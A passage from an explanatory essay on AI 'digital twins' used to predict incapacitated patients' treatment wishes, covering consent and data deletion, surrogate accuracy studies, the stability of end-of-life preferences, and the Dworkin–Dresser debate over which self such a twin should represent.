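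Consent to one interview doesn't automatically cover later updates or new uses. Participants in the study by Park and colleagues agreed only to academic research, so nobody may turn their interviews into a commercial panel. An operator who plans to combine an interview with later purchases or messages should say so at the start and let the person refuse the updates without losing the service.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that systems keep as little information as possible and let users inspect, correct and delete it. This would help accuracy as well as privacy, since the person can correct an outdated line in a readable profile within seconds. Deletion is harder if the operator keeps a complete archive or has fine-tuned a model on the data. Removing an old answer from the archive doesn't remove it from summaries or trained parameters, so the operator has to rebuild those too.

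## When the person can no longer be asked

A brain injury, a stroke or advanced dementia can leave the source person unable to answer questions. Nobody can then update the twin with new answers from that person or check whether its answers still match theirs. In 2024, Earp and colleagues proposed a medical tool for this situation, the personalized patient preference predictor.

### What the predictor would do

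Earp and colleagues begin with S, a 26-year-old married woman who suffers severe brain damage after a cardiac arrest. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial nutrition. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue. Under the standard of substituted judgment, they should make the choice she would make if she could.

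An earlier proposal, by the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler, would estimate her choice from surveys of people like her. The personalized version would fine-tune a language model on S's emails, posts and medical records. If she had planned ahead, it could also use her answers to questions about treatment, or her choices in experiments that set one value against another. After she lost capacity, relatives could add what they know. Developers could give the medical material more weight than, say, her shopping history by training on it more times.

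The model would predict which treatment S would want, how she would want others to decide (for example, how much say her family should have), and how certain she was about both. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp and his co-authors agree with a critic that the predicted treatment should be the one that fits a patient's deeper values, even if she would have chosen differently. A patient with a morbid fear of needles might have refused an intravenous drug that her own values favoured. A twin that reproduced her refusal would pass an ordinary fidelity test but give her family the wrong advice.

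### How accurate relatives are

The realistic alternative to a twin is usually a relative, and relatives are often wrong. The systematic review *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) covers 16 studies in which patients said what they would want in hypothetical emergencies and their surrogates, the people who would decide for them, guessed the answers. Across 2,595 pairs and 19,526 answers, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy. However, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists results from individual studies that range from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%, and includes a 1994 study in which prior discussion was associated with clearly higher accuracy.

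Many of relatives' correct predictions about treatment may require no knowledge of the individual patient. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested a rule that predicts any patient would want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would not want it otherwise. The rule and the surrogates were almost equally accurate on the scenarios that allowed a comparison.

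| Predictor | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogates | All scenarios in 16 studies | 68% |
| Surrogates | Scenarios the rule could cover | 78.4% |
| One rule for everyone | The same scenarios | 78.5% |
| Swiss machine-learning models | Wish for resuscitation | Up to 70.6% |

The last row comes from *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), the nearest thing to a test of the proposal so far. Its models predicted whether 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey on ageing would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another added the kind of data found in health records, and a third added richer information on personal preferences. All three did better than the participants' partners. None was a language model trained on one person's writing, and in April 2026 Earp and his co-authors were still working on a prototype of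 one.

An accuracy of 70.6% on a yes-or-no question should also be compared with a baseline. If 65% of participants wanted resuscitation, predicting "yes" for everyone would be 65% accurate. Two of the Swiss study's researchers, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, had earlier warned that a fine-tuned model might default to the most common view in its original training data. Such a model would not reflect the patient's own wishes, yet it could still appear as accurate as her relatives. A fair test would therefore report results separately for people with unusual wishes, since they are the ones a personal twin is supposed to help.

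*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* cites the interview twins of Park and colleagues as a sign of what may be possible, and suggests that "something like 85% accuracy" would be much better than most surrogates manage. But that 85% is normalised accuracy, while the surrogates' 68% is the share of answers they got right. If patients repeated 80% of their own treatment choices on a retest, the surrogates' normalised accuracy would also be 85%. The comparison therefore gives no reason to think surrogates are worse than twins, but it doesn't show that they are as good, because the two studies asked different questions.

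How accurate a twin has to be depends on its role. Earp and his co-authors argue that a predictor no better than relatives could still ease their burden, and would help patients who have no relatives. Nikola Biller-Andorno and other critics reply that a tool used to overrule surrogates or settle disputes between them should be demonstrably better than they are. The critics seem right about S. Her husband and parents disagree, and a prediction that is wrong three times in ten is weak grounds for siding with him against them.

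### Why a correct answer is so hard to confirm

Researchers can test a predictor on people who can still answer hypothetical questions, but not on the patients it is meant for. According to the news report *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live*, a researcher named Ahmad plans to come closer to those patients by testing models on patient data from Harborview, a hospital in Seattle. He can verify a prediction only if the patient survives and later confirms it.

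Survivors are a poor sample for this purpose. Patients who died after treatment was withheld cannot say whether they would have wanted it, and those who recovered have a reason to be glad they were treated. Illness may also have changed what they want, and *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* acknowledges that a recovered patient's answer may differ from the one she would have given before. It describes a better check, in which people are questioned shortly before they are likely to lose capacity and their answers are compared with predictions made from earlier data alone. This would also measure how outdated a twin had become by the time anyone needed it.

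### How stable treatment wishes are

*Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 59 studies that asked people about end-of-life treatment more than once. In 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Hospital patients and seriously ill outpatients were more consistent than older adults without a serious illness. People with more education and those who had already planned their care were also more consistent. Wishes to forgo treatment were generally more stable than wishes to receive it. The studies' intervals and definitions varied too much for the reviewers to calculate an overall rate of change.

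Two studies give some idea of how long older people's treatment preferences last. In *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013), 86% of 85 older people in Granada had the same preferences after 18 months. Illness and the death of a relative affected stability, but age and sex did not. *National End-of-Life-Treatment Preferences are Stable Over Time*, by Skolarus, Lin and colleagues, used survey responses from older Americans in 2012 and 2018. Physician's Weekly reports that, of those who would at first have rejected life-prolonging treatment, 92% gave the same answer six years later for a scenario of severe disability and 86% for one of severe pain. Some of that agreement would arise by chance if most older people reject treatment in such states.

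A newer review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), reaches the opposite conclusion. It covers 25 later studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences. The reviewers conclude that doctors should prepare families to make decisions when the time comes instead of relying on wishes recorded in advance.

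The two reviews conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Murali and colleagues counted anyone who changed an answer at least once, and some studies asked as many as seven times. If nobody's wishes changed but one answer in ten were a slip, 18% of patients would give different answers over two interviews and 52% would over seven, a rise of 34 percentage points. Among the 15 better studies in the review, each additional interview was associated with about 7 more patients in 100 changing an answer, or 35 more between two interviews and seven. The length of follow-up made no detectable difference. Random slips would produce this pattern, although 15 studies are too few to be sure that they did.

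Slips are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Changes in patients' answers were associated with their health, their mood and how well they understood their prognosis. The reviewers also cite a study that asked terminally ill patients every 12 hours about their will to live and found that it rose and fell with their condition. A twin built mainly from a patient's last week of messages could present a wish from a low point as a settled one. But a woman who refuses a ventilator after learning that her cancer is incurable has changed her mind for a good reason, and averaging that answer with her earlier ones would be a mistake. The twin needs a record of what she had been told when she gave each answer.

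These findings don't provide a yearly rate at which twins go out of date, like the one for political opinions, because no study here separates real change from noise. But the wishes of healthy older people were less stable than those of the seriously ill, which suggests that a twin built from what someone wrote in good health is more likely to be out of date and deserves the most caution. Most people would leave behind this kind of material.

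### Which self the twin should match

So far the target has been what the patient wanted when she was last able to decide. Philosophers disagree about whether that is the right target, and dementia makes the disagreement hard to avoid. Suppose a teacher wrote at 65 that she wanted no life-prolonging treatment if dementia left her unable to recognise her children. At 77 she is in that state. She enjoys music and meals, smiles at the nurses and shows no sign of distress. She develops pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

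The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *Life's Dominion* (1993), would follow the earlier refusal and withhold the antibiotics. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as comfort and pleasure, from critical interests, which concern what makes a person's life good as a whole. The teacher still has experiential interests, and antibiotics would serve them. But she formed her critical interests when she could reflect on her life, and in Dworkin's view she still has them even though she can't remember them. He also holds that autonomy protects people's capacity to shape their lives by their own values. Since she has lost that capacity, her present contentment does not override a decision she made while she had it.

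Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that doctors should give more weight to the patient in front of them. People who write such instructions know little about what dementia will be like for them, and a doctor cannot later explain new facts and ask them to reconsider, as with a competent patient. Many people also care less than Dworkin supposes about whether their lives form a coherent story. Dresser also questions whether the earlier person should have such power over a later one who may share few of the same memories or concerns. Dresser would treat the teacher, because the treatment is easy to bear and the life it would save seems pleasant. If the treatment were painful, or if the teacher were in constant distress, the same reasoning could favour stopping.

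Some evidence supports Dresser's point about ignorance. *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time* summarises a 2001 study in which some older adults who had rated a condition as worse than death later rated it as better than death. These reversals were more common after longer intervals. But those people could still reconsider, so Dworkin could accept their new judgements without giving the teacher's smiles the same authority.

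Much depends on why the teacher refused. If she expected dementia to be miserable, she was wrong about the facts, and even someone who follows Dworkin has reason to doubt that her values require her death. But she may have expected to be content and refused anyway, because she didn't want her life to end that way. In that case she had already taken her contentment into account, and Dresser could still object, but not by arguing that she was misinformed.

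### One twin, two verdicts

Suppose a twin built from the teacher's letters predicts that she would refuse the antibiotics. If her earlier wishes should decide her treatment, the twin is accurate, and the only changes in her views that matter are those between her last letters and the day she lost capacity. If her present interests should decide it, the prediction is twelve years out of date.

More data cannot settle which verdict is right, because the two views require different data. On Dresser's view, the twin needs a daily record of what the teacher enjoys. On Dworkin's, adding that record could make a good twin worse, because it would then answer for someone who can no longer revise her decision. An evaluator who reports a single fidelity score for such a twin has therefore adopted one of these views, perhaps without noticing.

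For Dworkin, the twin answers the central question, but for Dresser it can offer at most some background, such as which music the teacher used to love, since nurses and relatives can observe directly whether she is comfortable. She also has no answer about antibiotics for the twin to match.

*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* is closer to Dworkin because it aims at the values a patient held when last autonomous. But it would also consider what the patient seems to want now, both as a clue to her earlier wishes and as something that may deserve weight in its own right. The second reason raises Dresser's question again, which the predictor cannot answer.

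### The record that should come with the twin

Relatives who consult such a twin need to know which period of the person's life it represents. The record should give the date of each source and the date on which the person was last clearly able to decide. With dementia, the second date will often be a range, and messages written in that range may already reflect the disease. Earp and his co-authors imagine a predictor that supports its answer by citing an email of 6 June 1990, in which a man said he would never want to be kept alive the way a friend's father was after a stroke. They call the email relevant but not decisive. A family should also be able to see whether he repeated the view in later decades.

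Confidence should be reported as at least two figures, because a 60% prediction may mean that the model has little information about the patient, or that it has plenty and she was torn. Earp and colleagues warn that language models can sound sure of themselves whether or not they are right, so the figure for the model's own uncertainty should come from tests on treatment questions with people who could still answer. Any prediction should also come with the passages that support it and those that point the other way, so that relatives can judge whether the teacher was refusing dementia itself or the misery she expected from it.

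The record should list known changes since the last good data were collected, such as a diagnosis, a bereavement or a religious conversion, even when nobody knows how they affected her wishes. It should also include observations of her present behaviour, in a separate part that the twin does not use by default. Relatives and doctors can then weigh the two kinds of evidence openly.

Some of this can be done only while the person can still take part. Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style suggest that a predictor could draft a person's advance directive for her to correct. Her corrections would give a last dated check of the twin on the questions that matter most, and the signed directive might make the twin unnecessary for the situations it covers. She could also say whether her earlier or later self should prevail if she later seems content with a life she once refused. For Dworkin, that instruction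 would nearly settle the matter. Dresser could answer that the earlier self made this decision too, and knew no more about dementia than when she made the first.
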